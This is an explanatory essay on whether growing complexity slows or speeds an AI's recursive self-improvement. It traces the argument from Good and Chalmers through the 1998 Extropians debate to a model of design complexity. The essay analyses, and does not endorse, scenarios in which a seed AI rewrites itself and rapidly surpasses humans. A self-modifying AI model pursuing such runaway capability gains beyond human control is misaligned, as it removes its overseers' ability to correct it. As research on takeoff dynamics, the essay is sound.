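# Does complexity slow or speed the self-improvement of AI? The debate and its evolutionary analogy

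## What is meant by complexity, modifiability and recursive self-improvement?

An artificial intelligence that improves its own design may become more complex, and writers on the future of AI have long disagreed about how that affects its progress. Some expect each further improvement to take more work, slowing progress. Others think complexity is no obstacle, or even that it creates more places where a change can help, and they cite living things as proof.

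Transhumanists, who hope to extend human abilities through technology, argued the point on their mailing lists in the late 1990s, among them the Extropians list, whose open discussion of September 1998 Robin Hanson records in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Numbered premises make it easier to see what each side needs to be true. The *slowing argument* runs:

1. An AI that improves itself becomes more complex.
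2. The more complex a system is, the more work a further improvement takes.
3. The AI's capacity for that work does not grow fast enough to make up the difference.
4. So self-improvement slows as it proceeds.

The *enabling argument* starts from the same place:

1. An AI that improves itself becomes more complex.
2. The more complex a system is, the more points it has at which a change can help.
3. The AI can pick out the helpful changes without the search becoming much more expensive.
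4. So complexity does not slow self-improvement, and may speed it.

Both conclusions depend on premise 3, which a brief statement of either argument can easily leave out. A harder job can take less time if the worker has become more able, and having many places to make changes helps little if the AI cannot tell the few good changes from the many bad ones. Premise 1 is also open to doubt, although both sides grant it. For example, a programmer often improves a program by replacing a thousand lines of code with a hundred that do the same work.

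### Recursive self-improvement

The idea of recursive self-improvement goes back to the statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine "could design even better machines". This would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind, and people would not need to invent anything after the first such machine.

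David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, quotes the passage and restates its argument as a proof by induction. He starts with the first AI that is more intelligent than any human and calls the gap between it and its makers δ. If each AI in the series can build a successor more intelligent than itself by at least δ, then after enough steps the series reaches a system as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. The proof depends on this assumption about successors, which Chalmers calls the *proportionality thesis*, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Good's only ground for it is that design is an intellectual activity. Complexity, which is not part of the induction, enters the debate as one possible reason why the proportionality thesis might fail.

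Good had already considered that reason three years earlier. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he proposed teaching a machine how it was built and then asking it to design a larger and far more economical one. In an endnote, he wondered whether a brain, real or artificial, with more than a certain number of neurons might meet "insuperable problems of organisation", much as a business or a country can be too large. This would explain why people are not much more intelligent than they are. He thought other explanations more acceptable: a neuron may already be as small as it can be without too much noise in its signals, and a bigger head would make a person top-heavy.

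*Recursive self-improvement* is a process in which an AI improves itself or its successors, and the improved systems carry out the next round of improvement. The second condition separates it from simpler kinds of self-modification. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Roman Yampolskiy (2015) distinguishes software that merely rewrites itself, as some viruses do to escape detection, software that tunes its own performance, and software that improves its ability to improve itself. His example of tuning is a program that optimizes other programs for speed. If run on its own code, it might gain 20 percent in the first pass, 3 percent in the second, and nothing after a few more.

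Yampolskiy also describes a truly recursive system as one that theorists expect to escape diminishing returns. If that expectation were part of the definition, a process that slowed down would not count, and the dispute about complexity would be settled by definition. The wider usage in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is more helpful here. It covers cases where humans still do almost all the work and cases where AI does all of it, whether the gains quickly fade or explode.

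Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) describes one starting point for recursive self-improvement, the *seed AI*, which is built to understand and rewrite its own program. The LessWrong forum's entry *Seed AI* adds that it does this without human intervention, but Yudkowsky expected human programmers to dominate the early stages entirely, because a weak AI can understand only small pieces of itself. He also distinguished between weak and strong self-improvement. In a *weakly* self-improving process, an outside improver of roughly constant ability works on a growing store of material, as human brains have worked on human culture. In a *strongly* self-improving process, the improvements make the improver more intelligent. Yudkowsky classed evolution as weakly self-improving and knew of no natural process that was strongly so.

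A *takeoff* is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far greater ability. It is slow if it takes years or decades and hard if it takes days to months. Other sources use different terms or ranges. The wiki page *AI Takeoff* calls a takeoff soft if it takes years or decades. *Superintelligence 6* summarizes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scheme, in which a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. A three-year takeoff is therefore soft by the wiki's definition but moderate by Bostrom's.

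### Four things that people call complexity

Much of the disagreement comes from a single word with several meanings. Four of them matter here:

- the number of parts in a system;
- *coupling*, the degree to which changing one part forces or causes changes in others;
- the length of the shortest description from which someone could rebuild the system exactly, which mathematicians call Kolmogorov complexity;
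- the number of traits that must fit the environment together, as an animal's teeth, gut and legs must all suit the place where it lives.

A small example shows how they differ. Suppose two payroll programs each have 100 functions (named blocks of instructions) of ten lines, so that both are 1,000 lines long. Both must satisfy the same tax rules, pay dates and bank formats. In the modular program, the functions are divided into ten groups of ten. Any function may affect the others in its group, but only one function in each group exchanges data with the other groups. In the tangled program, all 100 functions read and write the same shared memory, so any one may affect any other. The modular program therefore has 495 pairs of functions that may interfere with each other, and the tangled one has 4,950. A programmer who changes a function has 99 others to check in the tangled program, but only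 nine in the modular one, unless the function is one that exchanges data with other groups.

Suppose that the ten groups in the modular program are near-copies, one for each country where the company pays staff. Someone could describe the program in perhaps 200 lines by giving one group in full and listing how the other nine differ, but the program would still have all its parts and links. If a government introduces a new reporting rule, the number of demands on both programs increases even before anyone changes their code.

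The example also shows why both arguments can look obvious. If both programs double to 200 functions and the groups stay at ten, each program has twice as many places where a programmer could make a change, as the enabling argument requires. In the tangled program, every change now requires 199 checks, about twice as many as before, as the slowing argument holds. In the modular program, an ordinary change still requires nine, and only changes to the functions that link the groups require more, 28 instead of 18. *Modularity*, the arrangement of parts in groups with strong links within groups and weak links between them, lets a system gain parts without a matching rise in the work needed to change most of them. We therefore can't conclude much from a system being "more complex" until we know in which sense it has grown.

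*Modifiability* is the ease with which someone or something can change a system for the better. It depends on both the system and whoever or whatever is changing it. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the genetic code, which translates 64 three-letter "words" of DNA into only 20 amino acids and a stop signal. Some words are therefore redundant, and reassigning one would allow new kinds of protein. But because nearly every protein in the organism relies on the present code, reassigning a single word would ruin the organism unless millions of other changes were made across the genome at the same time. Random mutation cannot make all these changes together, but a designer able to edit the whole genome at once could, though it would take a lot of work.

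### Three questions under one name

The question of whether complexity slows self-improvement can mean three things, and people often mistake evidence on one for evidence on another.

In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, the mathematician John von Neumann thought that machines below a critical size can only build degenerate machines, while each machine above it can build others "more complex and of higher potentialities than itself". Yampolskiy treats it as an open problem whether a system of any ability can deliberately invent a more capable, "and so a more complex", system. The phrase "and so" reflects the premise that greater ability brings greater complexity. J. S. Hall cautions that if humans can, given enough time, build an AI that is their equal, that AI could then build another equal, but it does not follow that either the humans or the AI could go on improving themselves without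 limit.

Bostrom calls the amount of effort an improvement takes *recalcitrance*, so a highly modifiable system has low recalcitrance. In his model, the rate at which intelligence grows equals the effort put into improving it, which he calls optimization power, divided by recalcitrance. The number of functions to check in each of the payroll programs is a crude measure of recalcitrance.

Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on whether the AI's ability to improve itself grows faster than the work each improvement requires. If the next improvement takes twice the work but the AI now works three times as fast, it arrives in two thirds of the time. If the work triples while the AI's speed only doubles, it takes half as long again. Chalmers gives a case in which a 10 percent gain in intelligence allows a gain of only 5 percent in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, halving each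 time. Every generation improves on the last, but intelligence never rises more than about 21 percent above its starting point. Growth equations are needed to work out which of these patterns a given increase in work would produce.

It is easy to confuse these questions when making either argument. A software engineer who reports that large programs are hard to change has evidence about how much work one improvement takes, but not about how fast an AI's ability would grow. If a biologist replies that complex organisms continue to evolve, this shows that improvement is possible without showing how difficult it is.

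### Why both sides turn to evolution

*Natural selection* is the process by which inherited traits spread through a population because the members that have them leave more offspring. The process has no foresight, so it favours a change only if the change helps its carriers reproduce immediately, in combination with genes that are already common. Yudkowsky illustrates the difficulty this creates for complex organs with an imaginary eye that needs five separate genes, for the retina, lens, cornea, iris and optic nerve. If each gene occurred independently in one fifth of the population, only one individual in 3,125 would have a complete eye. Complex organs therefore evolve through additions to parts that almost every member of the species already has.

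*Evolvability* is a lineage's capacity to produce heritable variation that selection can favor. Two species under the same selective pressure can differ in evolvability. If most mutations in one species disrupt several organs at once, selection will preserve few of them. Evolvability is a kind of modifiability in which blind mutation makes the changes.

A *genetic algorithm* imitates the method in software. The programmer starts with a population of candidate solutions, scores each with a "fitness function", copies the best with random alterations, and repeats the cycle many times. Scoring typically takes the most computation, as Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom point out in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). Yampolskiy counts genetic algorithms as self-improving software, but not as recursively self-improving, because the candidates get better while the procedure that produces them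 is unlikely to change fundamentally.

The enabling side cites evolution because it produced brains without a designer. Chalmers argues that AI is feasible because a process with no intelligence or forethought produced human-level intelligence, so humans, who have both, should in principle be able to do it much faster. On this view, if blind mutation could keep improving systems as intricate as animals, complexity can hardly prevent improvement. But Shulman and Bostrom point out that any creature able to ask how intelligence arose will find that its ancestors evolved, whether intelligence arises on most planets with life or on almost none, so the fact that it happened on Earth is weak evidence that it was easy.

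Those who think complexity slows self-improvement can point to how long evolution took to produce intelligence. Good called a baby the product of billions of years of evolution. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that simulating a billion years of activity in all the nervous systems on Earth within one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations a second. The most powerful supercomputer of the day reached 10^16. They added that engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, and that this might save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, which makes the estimate very uncertain.

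The long wait is also an uncertain measure of how hard brains were to improve. For most of that time selection did not specifically favour intelligence, and because a bigger brain uses more energy and delays maturity, in many environments it was no advantage overall. The pace was also uneven. Good noted that only about a million of those billions of years passed in human form, and Yudkowsky observes that development in the human line accelerated, partly because each adaptation for intelligence and language opened up new possibilities for the next. This is an example of the enabling argument, although the acceleration may owe as much to stronger selection for intelligence, which Yudkowsky also mentions. Neither the existence of brains nor their late arrival isolates the effect of complexity. To do that, biologists have to compare how fast simple and complex organisms adapt under similar selection.

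## What did the participants in the 1998 debate argue?

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on an idea of Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. Vinge expected people to create superhuman intelligence fairly soon. He called its arrival the *singularity* because he thought people would understand the progress that followed much less well than earlier advances. Thirteen people sent comments, Vinge replied to them, and from 6 to 20 September anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians list. Complexity came up there mostly in passing, but it became the main subject in December, when list member Billy Brown started a thread called "Challenge of Design Complexity".

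### Hanson, More and Vinge

In his own comment, Hanson (1998) criticized a popular account of how an AI would take off, in which an AI engineer redesigns itself to be 1 percent smarter, then uses the extra intelligence to do the same again, faster. If every improvement is equally hard and the first takes a month, each later one takes 1/1.01 as long as the one before. An endless series of improvements would then take only 101 months, by which time the engineer's intelligence would be infinite. But if each improvement is 1 percent harder than the last, every one takes a month, and intelligence grows at a steady 1 percent a month.

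Hanson thought AI self-improvement would get harder, because people make the easiest improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable concepts early, and each further year eventually adds less. Factory workers improve more and more slowly. Average IQ scores had risen for a century without accelerating. Computers had helped engineers for decades without speeding up Moore's law, the regular doubling of computer performance. "While engineers got smarter, their design tasks got harder," he wrote. Only this last example involves a product that became more complex. Students and factory workers run out of easy gains even if nothing around them becomes more complex, so Hanson's argument would also apply to an AI that stayed simple.

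Max More, a founder of the extropian movement, was certain that people would build human-level AI but doubted that much greater intelligence would follow quickly. He pointed out that humans already have human-level intelligence, yet cognitive scientists have not yet raised it. He argued that an AI that only thought faster would have little advantage over a large team of people who divided the work, and that enormous improvements might take years, decades or even centuries.

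In his replies, Vinge imagined an analyst in 2050 explaining why superhuman AI never came. He thought the most likely explanation was a rule he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the maximum effectiveness of a software system rises only with the logarithm of hardware performance. A millionfold improvement in hardware would then bring only twice the software gain of a thousandfold one, and attempts to build very large systems would keep failing. Vinge did not claim that the rule was true, and he admitted that he had no way to measure the effectiveness of software.

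Vinge said he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint if programmers went on planning their systems' behaviour in every detail, but would expect the singularity if they began to use unpredictable methods like those of biology for their most powerful systems. He thought biological methods would probably be more reliable for extremely large systems, and noted that people had trusted animals with their lives before. He therefore expected complexity to defeat conventional software engineering, but not necessarily programmers who used biological methods.

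Hanson later selected fifteen posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) from the September discussion. In one, written on 15 September, Vinge ranked the outcomes he thought most likely, while admitting that it was foolish to bet. He ranked a very hard takeoff in a network of many small processors first. His second was that there would be no singularity, because programmers would never get beyond software engineering and would "fail to manage complexity". Amplifying human intelligence tied for third with a gentle merging of people and machines into something like a single organism.

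Vinge's second outcome is a stronger claim than the slowing argument. In his scenario, human programmers never manage to build a superhuman AI, whereas in the slowing argument the AI exists but each improvement it makes to itself is harder than the last.

### Yudkowsky's model of a seed AI

Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, answered More with a model of how a seed AI would develop, based on three quantities. *Power* is the computing hardware the AI runs on. *Efficiency* is how much intelligence the AI gets from a given amount of power. *Intelligence* includes the AI's skill at rewriting its own code, so a gain in intelligence raises efficiency, which raises intelligence further. Power stays roughly fixed at first. It rises with general progress in computers, and rises sharply only when the AI is intelligent enough to improve the technology itself.

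The outcome then depends on how large each gain is compared with the one before. If each gain is a fixed fraction of the last, as in Chalmers's example, the AI soon gets stuck, which Yudkowsky called a bottleneck. If each gain leads to another at least as large, the process sustains itself. Yudkowsky called the point where this begins the Transcend Point.

He expected the main bottleneck to be architecture, the overall design of the program. An AI can tune the parts it already has without understanding its own architecture, but it needs that understanding to write new abilities for itself. He guessed that this would also be the last bottleneck, though he attached "no great force" to the guess. After overcoming it, the AI would pass human intelligence in what he called a sharp snap upwards and halt somewhere far above the human level.

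The size of the jump would depend on hardware. Suppose the first seed AI is so inefficient that it needs a hundred times the computing power of a human brain. Once it learns to use that power as efficiently as a brain does, it needs only 1 percent of the machine to match its old intelligence and can use the rest to become smarter. But if its programmers make it efficient from the start, it might reach human ability on a small machine, with no spare computing power. Yudkowsky thought it could then stay at the human level for up to ten years.

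He offered a better argument for More's doubt. Humans all have roughly the same intelligence, so perhaps every kind of mind gets stuck at about that level. He answered that a genetic program wires human brains, not human intelligence, so if brains have stopped improving, the limit may lie in that program. An AI with human programming skill would be different because it could use that skill to improve itself.

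This model has no separate term for complexity, but if a more complex program is harder to improve, the AI gets less efficiency from each gain in intelligence, and the loop stops sooner. Yudkowsky expected the gains to stay large because an AI would be an unusually good programmer. He imagined an AI with a "codic cortex" that perceived code as directly as people see shapes with their visual cortex. It could watch large stretches of its program run and would find errors very easily.

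Elsewhere in the same essay, Yudkowsky wrote that as code becomes more optimized, "it also becomes harder to understand". He was answering Damien Sullivan, another commenter, who held that a person with enough time and paper could understand anything a computer can compute. Yudkowsky argued that a brain with about 10^14 synapses could not represent the overall behaviour of a process with 10^18 states, even if the person worked through every step by hand. He also argued that a person could fail to understand even a short program if too many of its properties interacted.

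Yudkowsky was writing about humans reading the work of a superintelligence, but part of his argument applies to an AI reading itself. An AI's memory is also limited, so it cannot hold a complete model of everything it does and still have room to think about it. Like a human programmer, it needs summaries that leave out most of the detail. Optimization can make good summaries harder to find, because a program with many repetitions has a short description and Yudkowsky's ideal program has no repetitions. He reported that an insight had sometimes let him delete hundreds of kilobytes of his own code. The improved program may therefore be shorter but harder to read.

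The AI could get around this in several ways. It could keep a longer, well-organized version of its program for reading and editing, and generate the fast version automatically, as human programmers do with compilers. It could work on one part at a time, if few other parts depended on it. Its sense for code might also improve as the code became denser. Whether it would improve fast enough is an open question that Yudkowsky did not address. He discussed the AI's skill at reading code and the difficulty of optimized code separately in his essay, and did not connect them.

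### A few large insights or many small ones

Yudkowsky also posted his answer to More on the list, and on 8 September Hanson asked where Yudkowsky's growth estimates came from, if not from comparison with earlier cases. Hanson argued that people have been improving their own intelligence for a very long time, if intelligence includes what they know and how they organize themselves. He drew three lessons from that history. First, people try the easy improvements first, which offsets the advantage of being smarter. Second, a whole economy improves together, rather than a single creature improving itself. Third, easy, large gains are very rare, so most growth comes from many small improvements. He asked why an isolated seed AI should find a long run of easy, large ones.

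Yudkowsky replied that he was reasoning from the design of the AI, and that AI research had advanced through a few big wins in "a vast wasteland of useless failures". Hanson responded on 10 September that if half a dozen insights accounted for most of the progress in AI, someone could write them all on one short page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. He said this was plainly not so, which suggested that programmers need many small insights that take years to collect.

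Yudkowsky wrote most of the page that evening, with one sentence for each of five big wins. The insight behind neural networks, for example, was to capture a pattern in many small, trainable elements instead of programming it explicitly. He added that one can state the central idea of general relativity in two sentences, but understanding them takes years. He considered it one large and very complex insight that rested on a science full of smaller ones. He also cited a model by the biologist H. Allen Orr in which adaptation involves a few major mutations and many minor ones.

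This answers Hanson's claim about how to count insights, but not his worry about how much work they take. If someone must study for years before a large insight is useful, those years are part of the work, whether the result is counted as one insight or many.

Hanson and Yudkowsky both appealed to two programs by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat. *EURISKO* used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to explore a subject, and could also use them to improve the heuristics themselves. *Cyc* was Lenat's later attempt to give a computer common sense by supplying it with a huge stock of everyday facts. According to Hanson, Lenat had concluded from this work that researchers had found most of the big wins, and that further progress depended on collecting many small pieces of knowledge. Yudkowsky replied, "Lenat's wrong." He argued that EURISKO was a big win that came from a big insight, while Cyc relied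 on small insights and had failed all its major goals.

Cyc's troubles do not show whether an AI needs a great many small insights. Yudkowsky allowed that common-sense knowledge might be important, and he blamed the way Cyc stored it, as a network of linked concepts. If he was right, Cyc could have failed even if an AI does need many such insights. EURISKO is more useful evidence, because it was a real program that worked on its own methods and it did not take off. Yudkowsky thought it got stuck because it could not program new domains, which fits his architectural bottleneck. Lenat, as Hanson reads him, thought it lacked knowledge. The program's complexity is not the cause in either explanation.

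Another list member, John Clark, asked what would happen if progress needed a billion small insights but the rate of discovery increased astronomically. Neither side had answered this. Hanson replied on 11 September that he would first need a reason to expect such an increase. He did not pursue the question, preferring to return to Vinge's ideas. Clark's question shows why the size of the steps matters less than Hanson and Yudkowsky supposed, because an AI could take off through small improvements if it made them quickly enough, while a few large ones could be centuries apart.

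The last round, on 18 September, concerned computer hardware. Hanson quoted a scenario from another of Yudkowsky's essays, in which computers as capable as humans take over the research that makes computers faster. They need two years to double their own speed. The next doubling takes the same amount of thought, but they now think twice as fast, so it takes one year. The one after that takes six months, and so on, until speed becomes infinite after four years. The scenario does not account for the possibility that each doubling is harder than the last.

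Hanson pointed out that the world's population had tripled since 1930 without a matching change in the pace of hardware progress. He also did not expect twice as many hardware researchers to halve the doubling time, and he asked whether anyone had figures on the number of researchers. Yudkowsky replied the same day that he had meant the scenario only to illustrate positive feedback, and that nothing justified assuming the doublings would continue forever.

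Sullivan argued that a similar loop already existed. Engineers were using one generation of chips to design and simulate the next, and he did not think they could build current chips without that help. He expected further automation to continue the pattern, but saw no reason for growth to become explosive instead of exponential. If he was right, the designers' tools had been improving roughly as fast as the chips became harder to design.

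### Brown's argument from design complexity

On 14 December Brown (1998) argued that the earlier debates had neglected a major factor: "the more advanced a technology becomes, the more work it takes to improve it". He argued that technologies tend to become more complex as they advance, which makes more work for engineers. Better information technology sometimes makes up for this, but not always, and the human effort needed to design each new processor had risen steeply. He expected nanotechnology, the construction of machines atom by atom, to take far more design work, because some of the materials its supporters imagined would require a decision about every atom, or about 10^22 decisions per pound.

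Brown's argument for a slow takeoff has a second step. A self-improving AI soon exhausts what it can do on its present hardware. To become superintelligent, it probably needs computers built with nanotechnology, but it cannot design the nanotechnology unless it is already close to superintelligent. It therefore advances in jumps, each followed by a plateau while other technologies catch up, and complexity makes these plateaus long. Brown still thought the overall rate of progress would keep rising, but without a sudden break.

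Over the next four days Hanson, Yudkowsky, Michael Lorrey (1998) and Eugene Leitl posted in the thread. Hanson first repeated his September comment about engineers and their design tasks. Yudkowsky answered that none of Hanson's examples involved positive feedback. Rising IQ scores meant better brains, but they did not make evolution, which had designed the brains, any better at designing them. Moore's law improved hardware and design software, but not the engineers' brains. Each time an AI improves its own intelligence, he argued, it can see possible improvements that it could not see before.

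This is his best answer to the point about easy improvements, because the AI need not run out of them if each gain in intelligence reveals more. But the argument is about intelligence, not complexity. The AI would find the new improvements by understanding the program better, even if the program stayed the same size.

Hanson objected, in a passage that Yudkowsky quotes, that this relied on "a magic something else". IQ, knowledge, communication and design tools had all improved, yet Yudkowsky counted none of them as feedback into intelligence. Yudkowsky replied that a Neanderthal could have said the same about skulls and pointed sticks just before modern humans arrived. The previous period of intelligence had lasted three million years and the present one fifty thousand, and he expected the next to last a few weeks at most. But the present period is one sixtieth as long as the previous one,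 and the same reduction would make the next more than eight centuries long. His estimate of weeks therefore depended on his theory of the seed AI, which Hanson doubted.

On 15 December Brown put his own view into a formula:

progress per unit of time = (R × P × I) / (T × C)

R is the resources available to each researcher, P the number of researchers, I their average intelligence, T the present level of technology, and C the time and effort they spend communicating. T is in the denominator because more advanced technology is harder to improve. Brown agreed that nobody could say in advance whether the next 1 percent of intelligence would be 10 percent harder to gain than the last, half a percent harder, or no harder. He was confident only that an AI that kept enhancing one narrow ability would run into diminishing returns, because its other abilities could not handle the increasing complexity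 of the design.

Brown thought the outcome was different when research advanced on a broad front. In a second post that day, he argued that R × P had grown faster than T × C over the past 500 years, so progress had sped up even though each step was harder. Once technology could also raise I, he argued, the rate of progress would explode within "a few dozen feedback cycles" if growth was already moderately fast. Brown accepted the slowing argument's premise that complexity makes improvement harder, but he thought a society's capacity for the work would grow faster than the difficulty.

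Hanson doubted that progress had been accelerating, since economic data for the past half-century showed no acceleration. Brown replied that he meant technological progress, and that new inventions do not always show up in economic figures. Hanson answered that patent statistics showed, if anything, a slowdown. He also asked for a proper mathematical model, and complained that the formula left out the tendency to solve easier problems first. Brown said that T already covered this. This combined two causes that Hanson's examples keep separate, the growing complexity of a technology and the exhaustion of its easiest improvements. Brown thought a detailed model was impractical because nobody could put numbers on most of the terms. Without numbers, however, the formula cannot be used to determine whether its top or bottom grows faster.

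Brown concluded that a seed AI was unlikely to set off a singularity because, unless superintelligence turned out to be very easy to reach, a single AI could not invent everything it needed. His conclusion depends on hardware, and on the claim that only something close to a superintelligence could design better hardware. His formula alone does not show that a seed AI would fail. For one AI on fixed hardware, R, P and C hardly change, so the result depends on whether I grows faster than T, and Brown had already said that nobody could know that without trying.

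### Leitl's reply from biology

Eugene Leitl, who signed himself "'gene", attacked that claim on 18 December. In *Challenge of Design Complexity*, Leitl (1998) argued that a living organism is "the ultimate in complexity and robustness" compared with anything people have made, and that nobody designed it. Leitl thought engineers could use evolution too, and would be the bottleneck only if people insisted that they do the work themselves. Nanotechnology, Leitl argued, would make the necessary computation cheap.

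He proposed running a genetic algorithm on a very fast simulator, with a population of a few thousand designs and a new generation every second, which would test well over 100 million designs a day. He expected the algorithm to exploit physical effects that standard design software would miss. His example was a processor by the chip designer Chuck Moore, in which some areas heated up under certain timing conditions and changed how the transistors behaved. The remedy was to double the area of the hot spots. But a genetic algorithm could find such a remedy only if its simulator included the heating, and a more faithful simulator takes longer to test each design.

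Leitl used the same chip to dispute Brown's evidence about processors. He said that most of the bulk in modern processors came from the software that lays them out, and that people could do much better. If so, the rising effort that Brown described may reflect bad methods more than any law of technology. The example supports simpler design, but it gives little support to Leitl's claim that engineers are unnecessary, because Moore, who designed the better chip, was human.

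Leitl answered Brown's 10^22 decisions more directly by proposing a computer made of a three-dimensional array of identical, simple cells. Someone would have to find a good rule for one cell and then deal with power, cooling, and input and output, but would not have to decide separately about every atom. A system with an enormous number of parts can need few decisions if its description is short. This reply also keeps Leitl's case from being circular. He needed nanotechnology to make computation cheap, and Brown had said that nobody could design nanotechnology without a great deal of intelligence. If repetitive designs are good enough, people can build the first such computers without that much intelligence.

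Leitl, who said he was speculating, guessed that a genetic algorithm working on molecules would produce "fractal polymer shrubbery" that even a trained observer could hardly make sense of. A seed AI in Yudkowsky's sense improves itself by understanding its own design, so an AI evolved this way might find it very hard to improve itself except by more evolution, though Leitl did not discuss this. He thought a fast takeoff was possible but did not predict one. He feared that it would leave almost everyone behind, and wished he could share Brown's confidence that it would not happen.

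Brown answered him on 21 December, but neither man changed his mind. On 18 January 1999 Brown (1999) still thought it not very likely that a superintelligence would suddenly appear and set off an instant singularity. That September Leitl (1999) told Brown that AI would be comparatively easy with the methods of artificial life, which tries to grow lifelike behaviour inside a computer, and that AI coded by humans would never matter. Leitl also disagreed here with Yudkowsky, who had proposed in the earlier debate to use evolution only for small components of a seed AI. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone would have enough computing power to evolve a population of a thousand seed AIs before they had enough to build one that improved itself.

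### Premises that neither side defended

Brown inferred from technology in general that a better AI would be more complex, and nobody in the thread asked whether intelligence has to follow that pattern. Nobody measured how much harder complexity makes the next improvement, since Brown relied on an impression of processor design and Hanson had no count of the researchers. The slowing argument also requires that an AI's ability to do the work of improvement grow more slowly than the amount of work, which neither of them showed. Hanson's evidence came from humans with roughly fixed brains, and Brown believed that for society as a whole, ability grows faster than the work.

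The enabling argument has larger gaps. It depends on the premise that a more complex system has more points at which a change can help, which neither Leitl nor Yudkowsky claimed in these posts. Leitl's example of organisms shows that very complex things can arise without a designer, but not that complexity helped them improve. He also assumed that an algorithm could pick out the good changes with little computation, and he did not estimate how many more generations it would need for a design twice as complex.

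## Why would a more complex machine be harder to improve?

Nobody in the 1998 debate could say how much harder complexity makes an improvement, because nobody had a way to measure complexity. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, by McNerney, Farmer and two colleagues (2009; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2011), presents a model that includes such a measure and predicts how fast a technology should improve. The model is based on a common experience in engineering. When the parts of a machine depend on one another, a change that improves one part may make several others worse, so fewer of the changes that people try are worth keeping.

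### Improvement by trial and error

In the model, a technology has *n* parts, which may be components of a machine or steps in an industrial process. Its cost is the sum of the costs of its parts. Every change involves *d* parts, including the one the engineer meant to change, so *d* measures coupling. The parts are independent if *d* is 1, while a *d* of 5 means that every change also alters four other parts.

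The technology improves through repeated attempts, each with four steps:

1. Pick a part at random.
2. Find all the parts whose costs depend on it.
3. Draw a new random cost for each of them, including the part picked.
4. Keep the new costs if their sum is lower than before, and otherwise go back to the old ones.

Suppose a factory replaces the forklift that carries boxes across a room with a conveyor belt. If the belt saves 100 dollars a day but adds 150 to the daily cost of loading, the factory goes back to the forklift.

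The simplest case is a single independent part, where each attempt at improvement produces a new cost that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the present cost is 0.1, one attempt in ten finds something cheaper. Once the cost is down to 0.05, only one in twenty does. Each success halves the cost on average but takes about twice as many attempts as the one before, so the cost falls in inverse proportion to the number of attempts.

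Coupling makes successes rarer because several random costs have to be low at once. If a change affects five parts that cost 0.1 each, the five new costs must add up to less than 0.5, which happens in only one attempt in 3,840. After all five costs have halved, only one attempt in 122,880 succeeds. Success is then 32 times as rare, whereas halving the cost of an independent part makes its next success only twice as rare.

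The general result is a power law:

cost ∝ t^(−1/(γd))

Here t is the number of attempts, and γ (gamma) measures how hard it is to improve a single part. In the example γ is 1, and it is higher if cheap versions of a part are rarer. Once the law has set in, which takes many attempts, halving the cost requires the total number of attempts to grow by a factor of 2^(γd). With γ = 1:

| Parts involved in each change (d) | How cost falls | Total attempts needed to halve the cost |
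|---|---|---|
| 1 | t^(−1) | 2 times as many |
| 2 | t^(−1/2) | 4 times as many |
| 3 | t^(−1/3) | 8 times as many |
| 5 | t^(−1/5) | 32 times as many |

Manufacturing costs often follow curves of this shape. In a typical industry, each doubling of total production cuts the cost of an item by about 20 percent, which corresponds to a γd of about 3 if production is a fair stand-in for attempts. At that rate, total production has to grow between eight and nine times to halve the cost of an item.

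Improvement gets harder in this model even when the parts are independent, because the cheaper a part already is, the less often a random change lowers its cost further. This is Hanson's point about easy improvements, and it applies regardless of complexity. Coupling between parts makes the difficulty rise faster. Brown combined both causes in one term of his formula, the level of technology, but in this model they are separate.

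### The effect of having more parts

The number of parts, n, affects only how long the power law takes to set in, not its exponent. If a design has ten times as many parts with the same coupling, each part comes up for improvement a tenth as often, so the same proportional reduction in cost takes about ten times as many attempts. This factor of ten stays constant as the design improves, and a company with ten times as many engineers could largely cancel it by having them work on different parts at the same time.

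The same result counts against a simple version of the enabling argument. A design with more parts has more places to make a change, but each part accounts for a smaller share of the whole, so improving any one part helps less.

In real machines, some parts affect more parts than others do, and McNerney and colleagues extended the model to cover this. A part can improve when an engineer changes it or changes another part that affects it. How fast it improves depends on the easiest of these routes, the one that disturbs the fewest parts. The part whose easiest route disturbs the most parts holds back the whole technology. The number of parts that this route disturbs, called the design complexity, replaces *d* in the power law.

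In the modular payroll program described earlier, an ordinary function affects ten functions, counting itself, while a function that links two groups affects 19. The linking functions do not slow the program's improvement, because a programmer can improve them by changing an ordinary function in the same group. The design complexity is 10, and it stays at 10 if the company adds ten more countries. In the tangled program it is 100, and it rises to 200 when the program doubles in size.

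Taken literally, the model would require about 10^30 times as many attempts to halve the cost of the tangled program. Programmers need far fewer because they work out which of the hundred functions a change will break and repair those, rather than rewriting all hundred at random. McNerney and colleagues concede that an intelligent designer should do better than their random one. The random designer also learns nothing from failure, since each attempt ignores the earlier ones. *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (2019) notes that search models of this kind cannot explain why people who keep trying fall into two groups whose results diverge.

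The arrangement of the links between parts also affects how steadily a machine improves. In one simulation with seven parts, improving the hardest part meant changing at least four parts at once, while the next hardest required changing only two. The hardest part came to account for most of the cost, so the total barely changed for long periods and then fell sharply after a rare improvement. Progress was smoother when several parts were equally hard to improve. Brown had predicted plateaus because an AI would have to wait for other technologies to catch up, but a single part whose links make it hard to improve could also cause them.

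### The model and real technologies

McNerney and colleagues checked their formula against their own simulations. They also showed that power laws fit the historical costs of coal plants, ethanol, solar cells and transistors, but they did not measure coupling in any of these technologies. They proposed measuring it with *design structure matrices*, grids in which engineers record which parts of a product affect which others. If the model is right, technologies with higher design complexity should have improved more slowly.

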